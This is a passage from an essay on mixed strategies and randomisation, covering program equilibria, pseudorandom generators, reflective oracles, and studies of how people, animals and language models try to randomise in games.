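Another type of program replaces the simulation with a search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

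The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", one can also prove the statement itself. If the statement that the two copies cooperate is provable, each copy will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. One can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem one can also prove that the copies cooperate. Each copy finds that proof and cooperates. This version ignores the limit on proof length, but the argument can be extended to cover it.

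Oesterheld showed that his random program and this deterministic one also cooperate with each other. A stricter program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. Oesterheld's program would do so with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot defects against it if θ is higher than 1 − ε. The step that makes the calls end can therefore prevent cooperation with PrudentBot.

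*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, to check the theory of proof-searching programs. It also considers programs that can't see the opponent's code and instead receive a belief about it, which is a probability distribution over possible programs. In the paper's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more informative beliefs led to more cooperation.

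Every program in this framework returns one definite action for each input. Probabilities still describe a program's belief about its opponent and a player's random choice of which program to submit. Duclaux and colleagues call an equilibrium in which players randomise over programs a mixed program equilibrium, and Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists when the set of programs is finite. A theory of agents as programs can therefore use mixed strategies even if no program contains a random subroutine.

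### A program that no mixture can reproduce

A program with a random subroutine cannot always be replaced by a deterministic program picked at random beforehand. Megiddo (1994) showed this in *On Probabilistic Machines, Bounded Rationality and Average-Case Complexity*, and Icard gives a short version of the proof.

Consider a program that receives a whole number *n* and returns *n* random bits. Each of the 2ⁿ possible answers has probability 1/2ⁿ. One could try to reproduce this behaviour by drawing a deterministic program from a probability distribution and running it on the number it receives.

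Since a program is a finite text, all possible programs can be put in a numbered list. Their probabilities add up to one, so at least one program has a probability above zero, say 1/1,000. On input 10, this program always gives the same answer, so the mixture gives that answer with probability at least 1/1,000. The random program gives it with probability only 1/1,024. If the most likely program had a smaller probability, a larger *n* would show the same difference.

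The proof works only if the input *n* can be arbitrarily large. If *n* could be at most 10, a mixture of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely deterministic programs would match the random one exactly. Each would hold a different string of ten bits and return its first *n* bits. This agrees with Kuhn's theorem, which, as Icard notes, applies when the set of possible inputs is finite.

The difference can affect payoffs. Suppose a bank sets the length of Bob's password, and Alice, who knows how he chose his program, gets one guess. If Bob drew a deterministic program and one candidate had a 1/1,000 chance of being drawn, Alice can guess that program's output and have at least a 1/1,000 chance of being right, however long the password is. If his program instead draws the bits at random when the bank asks for a password, her chance of guessing a forty-bit password is about one in a trillion.

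Bob could get the same protection by drawing an infinite string of bits beforehand and reading each password from it. Each string determines a password of every length, so drawing one at random is a mixed strategy over complete plans. But almost none of these plans can be written as a finite program, and Bob would need unlimited storage to keep one. With a random subroutine, he needs only as many bits as the bank requests.

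## Where the random numbers come from and what they cost

With a fixed number of fair coin tosses, a program can produce only some probabilities exactly. Waldegrave's three eighths takes three tosses, which have eight equally likely results. Rock-paper-scissors requires playing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. *T* tosses have 2ᵀ equally likely results, so every probability the program can produce is a whole number divided by 2ᵀ. No such fraction equals one third, because 3 does not divide any power of 2. Halpern and Pass point out that any program with a fixed limit on its running time has this problem, since it can read only a limited number of random bits.

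A player with a fair coin can choose rock, paper or scissors with equal probability by letting the number of tosses vary. The player tosses twice and plays rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. If both tosses land tails, the player starts again. Each attempt succeeds three times in four, so the procedure takes 4/3 attempts on average, or 8/3 tosses. The number of attempts has no upper limit, but the chance of needing more than ten is about one in a million.

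Halpern and Pass also describe a method for any probabilities that a computer can calculate to any required accuracy. The program uses its tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and stops once the digits show which side of the relevant boundary the number is on. For Paul the boundary is 3/8. If the first digit is a 1, the number is at least 1/2 and he holds his seven without tossing again. He needs 1.75 tosses on average. With two options, each toss has at least an even chance of being the last, so the average is never more than two. The method also works for irrational probabilities, and Nash showed that some games require these in every equilibrium.

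### Charging for the coin

These tosses use few resources, but even a tiny payoff penalty for randomising can matter. A version of rock-paper-scissors by Halpern and Pass has no equilibrium. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the game deducts 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same throw and 2 for using one that randomises.

If a player randomised in equilibrium, they could save 1 by always playing the best throw in their mixture, since no mixture beats the best of its throws. So nobody randomises in equilibrium. But no pair of fixed throws is stable either, because if the throws tie, either player could win by switching, and if one player wins, the loser should switch.

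The proof works even if randomising lowers a player's payoff only very slightly compared with a fixed throw, because any reduction breaks the usual tie between them. But if both players randomise evenly and this lowers each player's payoff by *c*, neither can gain more than *c* by changing, so for small *c* they are very close to an equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass get the same result without penalising randomness directly. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty but later steps do. A program that sometimes runs longer is penalised more than a fixed throw, so no player would use one in equilibrium. The only possible equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly one third each, which a program that always stops within 10,000 steps cannot do, so the game has no equilibrium. Such a program can come extremely close to exact thirds by tossing coins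 until the unpenalised steps run out, then playing rock if the tosses haven't yet picked a throw.

A player who fears that his opponent has found out his strategy has a reason to give up some payoff for a coin flip. In the matching pennies example based on Reny and Robson's model, if Even thinks there is a one in ten chance that Odd has found out his strategy, he should give up as much as 0.1 in payoff for a fair flip.

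Limits on computing time can also seem to favour randomness. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a player must say whether a large number is prime. A correct answer is worth 2, a wrong one −1,000, and declining to answer 1. They suggest that a randomised test might finish within the time limit when every deterministic test is too slow. Using it would be strictly better than declining if it erred less than about once in a thousand times. However, the player knows how likely each number is to come up so, by the Bayesian argument, at least one fixed string of bits must do as well on average as random ones. A deterministic program could have that string built in. The randomised test is strictly better only if finding or storing the string lowers the player's payoff. In any case, the test uses randomness only to work out the answer, which is almost always the same for a given number.

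### When randomising is free

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist if randomising is free. They assume that each player starts with a finite list of deterministic programs, and that the players' private information can take only finitely many forms. Players may also use any program that draws one of the listed programs at random and runs it, as long as a computer can carry out the draw. Randomising is free if the draw itself does not reduce the player's payoff, though running the drawn program may. The payoffs and the probabilities of the private information must be numbers that a computer can approximate as closely as required.

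In the proof, Halpern and Pass treat each listed program as a pure strategy and subtract its running cost from its payoff. The result is an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. They then show that at least one equilibrium has computable probabilities, so a program can draw from it by the digit method described above. An equilibrium therefore exists even when computation is costly, provided that choosing between programs costs nothing.

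They add that this condition is easy to justify on Aumann's reading, where the probabilities are the other players' beliefs. Each player runs one deterministic program, so no random draws are needed. The only remaining assumption is that the players' beliefs are computable. This supports the belief reading, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the probabilities to describe a random subroutine, because that subroutine needs a source of random numbers.

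### Stretching a short seed

A pseudorandom generator reduces the number of coin flips an agent needs, because only the seed has to be random. The long sequence it produces is not truly random, since a seed of 100 bits can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences, however long they are. But an observer limited to programs below a certain size and running time can't use the sequence so far to guess the next bit with a probability noticeably above one half.

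One construction starts with a function that rearranges the strings of a given length and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The seed consists of two random strings, *x* and *y*. The program applies the function to *x*, then to the result, and so on, once for each bit it will need. It turns each result into a single bit by counting the positions where both the result and *y* have a 1, and recording whether the count is odd. It then uses these bits in reverse order. To predict the next bit, an opponent would have to learn something about the string one step earlier in the chain, which means working backwards through a function that is hard to reverse.

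*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that a pseudorandom generator is enough for matching pennies against an opponent limited to fast programs. Suppose a fast program could beat the generator's sequence noticeably more than half the time in a particular round. Anyone could then test whether a sequence is random by playing it against the program and seeing who wins that round, because the program wins exactly half the time against truly random moves. By definition, no fast test can tell a pseudorandom generator's output from truly random moves noticeably better than chance, so no such program exists.

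An opponent with unlimited computing power could try every seed and keep those that fit the moves so far. A machine checking a billion billion seeds a second would take about 40,000 years to try every 100-bit seed. But an opponent who can read the seed from the agent's memory can immediately predict every later move. Icard otherwise assumes that randomising devices use no resources, but notes that generating even pseudorandom bits takes some.

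Halpern and Pass illustrate this with a tennis match. The server chooses left or right for each of *ℓ* serves and may use only a few true random bits. The receiver can try to guess, gaining 1 when right and losing 1 when wrong, or not guess at all. If a generator keeps the receiver's chance of a correct guess to at most 1/2 + ε, guessing gains at most 2ε*ℓ* over the match. For 1,000 serves and an ε of one in a million, that is 0.002 points. If the effort of guessing costs more than this, the receiver shouldn't bother, and the server has no need for better random numbers. (Halpern and Pass set the cost at ε*ℓ* + 1, which is enough only if ε*ℓ* is at most 1.)

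The equilibrium holds only if running the generator takes the server no effort. If it took even slight effort, a server whose opponent wasn't guessing would do better to serve left every time, and the receiver would then start guessing. Halpern and Pass also concede that a theorist can turn any computable set of strategies into an equilibrium by choosing how much effort each computation takes. A model like this explains how people behave only if there is separate evidence about how much effort computation takes them.

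### How many coins a long game needs

Budinich and Fortnow worked out how many fair coin flips two players need for *n* rounds of matching pennies. In the exact equilibrium, each player flips once per round and so needs *n* flips. With fewer, they may still reach an approximate equilibrium, in which neither can raise their average payoff per round by more than some amount γ. If both players have the same number of flips and unlimited computing power, such an equilibrium exists exactly when each has at least (1 − γ)*n* flips.

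Suppose Odd can flip only 80 coins over 100 rounds. Even can list the 2⁸⁰ ways the coins could land and the moves Odd would make in each case. In every round, Even plays the face that most of the remaining cases predict, then crosses out the cases that were wrong. If half the cases predict each face, Even wins nothing on average but learns one bit about Odd's coins. If three quarters of them agree, Even wins half a penny on average and learns about 0.8 bits. If they all agree, Even is certain to win a penny and learns nothing. Expected winnings in pennies plus bits learned always come to at least one per round, or at least 100 over the whole game. Even can learn at most 80 bits from Odd's coins, so Even wins at least 20 pennies on average.

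Conversely, over 100 rounds, 80 coin flips each are enough to limit the possible gain from changing strategy to 0.2 a round. Both players flip coins for the first 80 rounds. After that, Even always plays heads and Odd alternates between heads and tails, so each wins half of the remaining 20 rounds. Either player could win all 20 by changing, which would raise their average payoff over the 100 rounds by 0.2.

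If the game never ends but later payoffs count for less, a finite number of coins is enough. When each round counts for 90 per cent of the one before, 66 coins keep the total possible gain below 0.01, because the rounds after the 66th count for so little.

Listing 2⁸⁰ cases is far beyond any real opponent, so Budinich and Fortnow also considered players limited to polynomial time, whose computing time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. If one-way functions exist, such players can closely approximate equilibrium with far fewer coins when *n* is large. About √*n* coins are enough, and so is any smaller power of *n*. One-way functions are easy to compute, but no fast program can reverse them on typical inputs. Their existence is also necessary, because pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

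Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended this work to other games. They measure randomness by entropy, which counts a fair coin flip as one bit and an even draw from three throws as about 1.58 bits. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, players with unlimited computing power must play an equilibrium of the single round in every round they reach. Otherwise, one player could gain extra in that round and then play the mixture with the best guaranteed expected payoff, and the opponent could not punish this. A thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors therefore require about 1,585 bits from each player.

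Hubáček and colleagues also studied players with limited computing power, on the assumption that one-way functions do not exist, not even ones that are hard to reverse only for some input lengths. In a repeated zero-sum game where no pure strategy is always at least as good as the others, these players need random bits in proportion to the number of rounds, as players with unlimited computing power do. If a player's random bits grow more slowly than that, a fast opponent can learn enough about the seed from the early moves to predict a later one. The proof guarantees the opponent only a small gain, equal to an advantage in a single round. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a fast opponent could do much better.

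By December 2026 nobody had proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be solved quickly. Particular generators rely on narrower assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and any of these could be false even if one-way functions exist.

Players need so many random bits because their interests conflict. Hubáček and colleagues add two options, Cooperate and Punish, to matching pennies. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If one shows heads or tails while the other cooperates, the first gets 6 and the other gets −3. A player can get at most −3 against someone who punishes. The players can cooperate in every round but the last and then flip one coin each. Anyone who stops cooperating early gains 3 at once but then loses at least 3, because the other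 player punishes from then on. So one coin each is enough, however many rounds they play.

### An oracle that answers at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes idealised agents whose randomness comes from predicting one another rather than from coins or a seed. Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation can call each other forever, and if both could predict perfectly, matching pennies would lead to a contradiction. A reflective oracle avoids both problems. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program return 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even if the program consults the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random, with a fresh draw for each question.

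A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. It returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so an oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle says yes with probability *x*, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. The answers are consistent only when this is exactly one half, so the oracle must say yes with probability one half.

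In matching pennies, each agent is a program that asks the oracle which face has the higher expected payoff and plays it. To put this as a yes-or-no question, the agent describes a small test program that returns 1 more than half the time if heads is better and less than half the time if tails is better. The agent never runs the test program, but only asks the oracle about it. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and Odd plays heads with probability *q*. Even's test program runs Odd's program to find the payoff of each face, then returns 1 with a probability of one half plus half the difference between them. On average this works out as

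1/2 + [*q* − (1 − *q*)]/2 = *q*.

So Even's best choice depends on whether Odd plays heads more than half the time, and by the same calculation, Odd's depends on whether Even plays tails more than half the time.

If *q* were above one half, the oracle would have to tell Even to play heads every time, and then tell Odd to play tails every time, which would make *q* zero. If *q* were below one half, Even would always play tails and Odd would always play heads, which would make *q* one. So *q* must be exactly one half, and the same reasoning applies to Even. The oracle has to answer both questions at random, with equal chances of each answer, and this produces the mixed equilibrium.

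By the same reasoning, the oracle's answers must make Column play Left one time in eight in the game with the large prize, although neither agent's program contains that number. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions consistently. At least one such oracle exists by a fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of the one Nash used.

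These agents act on random results that they request, as the subroutine argument requires, and they need no reason to prefer mixing because they follow the oracle's answer. But their probabilities depend on the oracle as well as on their programs. The two hunters could run the same programs with any of three oracles. With one, they would both always hunt the deer, with another they would both take hares, and with the third each would hunt the deer half the time.

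### Learning with a shared oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues considered agents that already know the game and one another's programs. Researchers later studied whether agents can learn to play an equilibrium. A Bayesian player can learn to predict an opponent only if its initial beliefs give some probability to what the opponent does, a condition theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to meet when both players are Bayesian, because one player's best reply to its beliefs may not be among the strategies the other considers possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set.

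*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the proof that Bayesian players who repeat a known game forever come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care almost entirely about the current round, they end up playing heads about half the time. Players who don't know the game can still learn to play approximate best responses. To do this, they draw a theory of their surroundings at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it for a while before drawing again.

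An older argument by Foster and Young seems to show that rational players almost never randomise. If every payoff includes a small random bonus that can be any real number, the expected payoffs of heads and tails are almost never exactly equal, so one option is almost always better. Harsanyi used such bonuses to explain mixed strategies without assuming that players randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the bonuses can't be arbitrary real numbers in their setting, because programs have to generate the payoffs. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs enough to make the two expected payoffs exactly equal.

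It has this influence because some programs never finish. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must pick a number between 0.5 and 0.7 and answer as if the program returned 1 with that probability. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses this definition and allows random answers only when the threshold in the question equals the number the oracle picked. It applies the oracles to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses agents that belong to the world they are predicting. It notes that even an earlier design that predicts its own actions keeps its models of itself and the world separate.

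No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate some of them. Its estimates eventually settle on the right values, though the program can never determine how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues think it is a bigger problem that all players are assumed to use the same oracle, which is hard to justify for opponents. More speculatively, they suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

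## How well people, animals and language models randomise

Playing a mixed strategy requires the ability to choose the right probabilities and the ability to draw from them independently, so that earlier moves give no clue to the next one. A player who alternates heads and tails in matching pennies shows each face half the time, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. Flipping a fair coin makes the draws independent, but it is poor play when the right probability is one eighth.

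An experimenter usually sees only the choices. Their frequencies are evidence about the first ability, and their order is evidence about the second.

### People asked to be random

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach claimed that people cannot produce a random series even when they try. Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments in which adults tried to imitate a random process such as tossing a coin or throwing dice. Depending on the experiment, they had between 2 and 26 options and produced series of 20 to 2,520 items. Nearly all the experimenters found systematic departures from randomness, most often too much alternation, such as choosing tails too often after heads.

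One experimenter reported that people randomised well when stamping an X or an O on cards. Wagenaar suspects that bored participants kept using the stamp they were already holding, which would have cancelled out the usual tendency to alternate too often.

People may alternate too much because they try to balance the options within short stretches, or because they can't keep track of what they have already produced. They may also have a mistaken idea of what a random series looks like. Some experimenters tested this by asking people to pick the random series out of a set. Two reported that people could do it. Three others, including Wagenaar, found that people could not, and that they preferred series with too much alternation. Wagenaar warned against drawing strong conclusions from these conflicting results, because no two of the 15 experiments differed in only one respect.

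None of these people had an opponent. In a 1992 experiment by Rapoport and Budescu, which Icard describes, participants played a competitive game for money. Although nobody had asked them to be random, their sequences passed fairly stringent statistical tests, and most of the easily detectable patterns disappeared. A few participants used simple fixed strategies and did at least as well as they would have by playing randomly, in some cases because they had correctly guessed that their opponents were predictable.

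People can still choose in patterns when they compete. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, each of 25 pairs played a card game 105 times, for five cents a round. In equilibrium, each player shows a joker 40 per cent of the time and each of three number cards 20 per cent of the time, and a joker wins as often as a number card. Walker and Wooders (2001) reanalysed the results in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, using tests that about one player in twenty would fail by chance. Ten of the 50 players failed the test of equal win rates, and 15 failed the test of independent draws. Thirteen of those 15 had switched between jokers and number cards too often.

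In *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, Eliaz and Rubinstein (2011) studied students playing repeated matching pennies. One player entered a 0 or a 1, the other tried to guess it, and the winner of each round got 50 cents. According to Science News' *The tell-tale anecdote*, the guessers won 53 per cent of the time. Their opponents were thus only slightly predictable, and guessers earned an average of 1.5 cents a round more than they would have by chance.

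### The pull of one's own prize

Randomising is easier when the right probabilities are obvious, as they are for fair coin flips. They are much less obvious in Goeree and Holt's game with one large prize, where Row should play Top half the time whatever the size of the prize. The share of students in Row's position who chose Top was 48 per cent when the prize was 80 cents and 96 per cent when it was 320 cents.

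The students in Column's position came much closer to equilibrium. With the larger prize, 16 per cent of them chose Left, compared with the 12.5 per cent that equilibrium requires. That small excess was enough to justify the Rows' preference for Top, which earned an average of about 85 cents against these Columns, while Bottom earned about 74. The few Columns who chose Left earned about 42 cents, when Right would have earned them 78.

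Each student played this version only once, so the percentages are shares of a population. They give no evidence about whether any student randomised.

### Tennis serves

Professional athletes have practised being unpredictable for years, and mistakes are costly for them. A tennis serve is also simple enough to analyse as a game. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans one way in anticipation. Walker and Wooders give a hypothetical example, with the server's chance of winning the point in each case:

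| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the receiver leans left two times in three and the server serves to the left eight times in fifteen. The server then wins 65 per cent of points with either serve. If the receiver leaned each way equally often, serves to the left would win 68.5 per cent of points and serves to the right 61 per cent. Comparing the server's two win rates therefore tests whether the receiver leans each way with the equilibrium probabilities. The order of the serves can be used to test whether the server draws each one independently.

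Walker and Wooders used videotapes of ten important matches between top male players. They treated each server on each side of the court as a separate game, which made 40 games. The two win rates differed by more than chance would readily explain in only one game, and chance alone would produce about two such games. However, the test could easily have missed a mistake. If all the receivers had leaned each way equally often in games like the example, the test would have failed to detect it 42 per cent of the time.

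The order of the serves did not fit the theory. Players changed direction too often, as people do in the laboratory, though the pattern was weaker than among O'Neill's card players.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the analysis with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by a computerised ball-tracking system. The men's win rates again fitted equilibrium closely, even with so much data, but the women's fitted less well. The statistical test includes a random draw, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times. It rejected equal win rates in 45 per cent of the runs for women's first serves and in none for men's. The women's departure from equilibrium came from matches in which the receiver ranked below the median. Against higher-ranked receivers, the server's two win rates were equal, as the theory predicts.

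Both men and women changed direction too often. The average correlation between one first serve and the next was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women, where independent draws would give about zero. If a player serves to each side equally often overall, the probability that a serve to the right is followed by another to the right is about 0.42 for a man and 0.34 for a woman. If the same pattern held after serves to the left, a receiver who knew about it could hold the server in the example above to about 63 per cent of points using the men's figure and 61 per cent using the women's, instead of 65. The habit was weaker among higher-ranked men, but not among higher-ranked women.

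Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, dispute both conclusions. They add serves aimed at the receiver's body, which the earlier studies left out, and treat the server as trying to win a whole service game, the run of points in which one player serves. They also allow for muscle memory, so how well a serve works can depend on where previous serves went. With these changes, they reject equal win rates for most of the elite players they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. They calculate that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent by choosing his serve directions better.

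That figure assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving as before. The improved plan is a pure strategy, and Anderson and colleagues advise against using it because receivers would eventually learn it. The scoring system also magnifies small advantages. A player who wins 55 per cent of points on serve wins about 62 per cent of service games. So the individual errors may be small, as Gauriot and colleagues' results suggest, even if correcting all of them would help a lot.

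Muscle memory could also explain the frequent changes of direction. If repeating a serve makes it less effective, the best probabilities depend on the last serve, and the serves of a player in perfect equilibrium will be correlated. The serves are clearly not independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it is uncertain how much of this is a failure to randomise.

### Penalty kicks

In a football penalty, the kicker and goalkeeper choose a side at almost the same moment, and there is no second attempt as there is with a tennis serve. How well they randomise is hard to test because any one kicker takes few penalties and rarely faces the same goalkeeper twice, so the probabilities of choosing each side should vary from kick to kick.

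Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) studied all 459 penalties in the top French and Italian leagues over three years, and looked for predictions that would still hold when they combined data from different pairs of players. The theory predicts, for example, that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do, and they did. Among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, five had scoring rates that differed enough between directions to fail a test that two or three would fail by chance. Gauriot and colleagues describe this as weak evidence against equilibrium.

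Palacios-Huerta (2003) analysed 1,417 penalties and concentrated on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30. Only two kickers had clearly different scoring rates on the left and right. He also found that the players' choices looked like independent draws, unlike tennis serves. Penalties are usually days or weeks apart, which may make it easier for players to avoid reacting to the last one. Gauriot and colleagues object that his analysis treats each kicker as if he always faced the same goalkeeper.

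In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) avoided that problem by having junior footballers take penalties repeatedly against the same opponents. The results were consistent with the theory, so players don't need to be professionals to mix well at a game they know.

Skill at randomising in one game may not carry over to others. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers also played equilibrium strategies in abstract laboratory games. Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate this in 2010, and Wooders argued in the same year that the original data didn't fit equilibrium.

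### Pigeons, rats and songbirds

Pigeons have no theory of randomness that could mislead them. In a 1993 experiment by Machado, which Icard describes, a pigeon repeatedly pecked a left or right key. The more evenly its sequence of pecks covered all the possible short patterns of a given length, the more likely it was to receive food.

When the patterns were single pecks, the best fixed method was to alternate left and right, and the pigeons routinely learned it. For patterns of two pecks, repeating left-left-right-right covers all four possibilities equally, and the birds learned this too, with slightly more difficulty. For patterns of three, the shortest repeating sequence that covers all eight is

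left, left, left, right, left, right, right, right.

No pigeon learned it, and almost all of them eventually pecked in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from tossing a coin. Icard interprets this as randomness replacing memory, and cites a 1985 experiment by Page and Neuringer with a similar outcome, in which pigeons were rewarded for varying their sequences of eight pecks.

The pigeons seem to have been better at independent draws than Wagenaar's human participants, but their task was easier in one respect, because the right probabilities were always one half. The experiment doesn't show that a pigeon could learn to peck left one time in eight. It also doesn't show where the variation came from. Wagenaar points out that no finite set of tests can prove that a series is random, although a single regularity is enough to prove that it isn't.

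Arntzenius thought it obvious that people have no chance device in their brains. Icard replies that there is evidence of something like one. Neurons in the cortex signal features such as the orientation of a line by how often they fire on average, but the exact timing of the firing looks random. A neuron's firing seems to follow predictably from its membrane voltage, so the randomness may come from smaller-scale processes, perhaps from individual molecules. Icard concedes that nobody knows how far this noise affects behaviour, or whether an animal can use it strategically. A noisy part of the brain counts as a random subroutine only if the rest of the decision process can trigger it when needed and act on its output.

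Tervo and colleagues (2014) rewarded rats for choosing the side that a computer opponent had failed to predict. The rats learned to outguess weaker opponents. When they faced one they couldn't outguess, they switched to apparently random choices that took little account of earlier results. The switch depended on signals from the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that normally helps animals learn from results. The rats could therefore turn on this randomness when they needed it, but the experiment didn't show how their brains produced it.

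In young zebra finches, a forebrain region called LMAN adds variation to the song while the bird is learning it. When Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee temporarily silenced this region in 2005, the song immediately became much more uniform. So a distinct part of the bird's brain makes its behaviour vary, which is close to what Arntzenius thought nobody had. But the experiment doesn't show that the bird can use this variation in its singing to choose between two actions with particular probabilities.

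### Language models and stated probabilities

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, literally contains a random subroutine. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are. This sampling might let the model play mixed strategies well.

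Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times in separate conversations. When they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45 per cent, it did so twice in 100 attempts. All eight models almost always gave the answer that was supposed to be more likely, even when the difference was tiny. Asked to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal chances, Gemini chose "sun" 98 per cent of the time, averaged over both orders of the two words. When the stated chance of "sun" was 49 per cent, Gemini never chose it, even with "sun" listed first. Raising the temperature to its maximum had almost no effect on Gemini's answers in the "1" or "0" task.

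The sampler produces an answer 45 per cent of the time only if the model assigns it a probability of 45 per cent, but these models assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with a single correct answer causes this.

The models made a different error when asked for several draws in one reply. Their second answer tended to compensate for the first. When asked for ten answers, each with a 15 per cent chance of being a 1, most models usually gave exactly one 1, whereas independent draws would do so about 35 per cent of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 3 gave no 1s in about 99 per cent of its replies.

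The models can often work out the right probabilities. In another task, a piece of genetic material matched two genes equally well and, given the number of earlier matches, the model should have assigned it to gene A 40 per cent of the time. All five models in this test worked out the 40 per cent figure but almost never chose gene A.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) found the same failure in six newer models. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The others were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, none of which was its company's most capable model. Foster gave each model nine target probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent, and varied the letters that stood for the options and the order in which they appeared.

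Reasoning step by step before answering did not help. With reasoning on, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely option in all 3,840 replies where the two probabilities were unequal. Qwen's average error was 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. Always choosing the more likely option produces an average error of at least 15.4 points over these nine targets, so reasoning removed most of the variety that the sampler provided.

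Foster also gave the models their own earlier choices over ten decisions in a row. When the target was one half, five of the six now chose each option about half the time, but they did so by switching after 80 to 99 per cent of their choices. All 48 of Gemma's sequences had exactly five of each option, while fair coin flips would produce about 12 such sequences. Wagenaar found the same error in people, but in a much weaker form.

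A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 almost eliminated the problem. The models used it in nearly all of these decisions and compared the number with the target probability. Their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3 points, about what perfect draws would produce in samples of this size. The models can therefore act on a random result if they request one, but their built-in sampler does not give them one they can use this way.

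### Language models in games

Foster also had the models play Goeree and Holt's game, with Row's large prize at two, four or eight times the smallest payoff. The opponent was "another participant" and the money was imaginary. Without the tool, all six models responded to their own prize. With the largest prize, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of their replies as Row, almost exactly as often as the students had.

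With the smallest prize, the models nearly always chose whichever option came first in the question. Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. The combined results seemed to fit the equilibrium probability of one half for each option only because Foster had listed each option first half the time.

Foster read 48 replies from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku in which the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then argued for one definite action. In one, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one". In a single game at equilibrium, this doesn't lower the model's expected payoff, but an opponent who can predict the choice can exploit it, for instance after seeing how other copies of the same model play.

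In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) tested whether models would randomise if someone else made the draw. Two players each had seven horses of different speeds, and each entered one horse per round until none were left. It is an equilibrium for both players to choose at random among their remaining horses. In every round, the experimenter offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which it could use or ignore.

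The weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly followed their own plans, even when told that random choice was the equilibrium. The stronger ones, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the random horse more often after this hint, especially against one another. Against weak opponents they went back to definite plans and exploited the opponents' habits. This is good play, and Montmort would have recommended it, so a model that ignores the random horse may still understand the game. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments under each set of instructions, so the results are rough.

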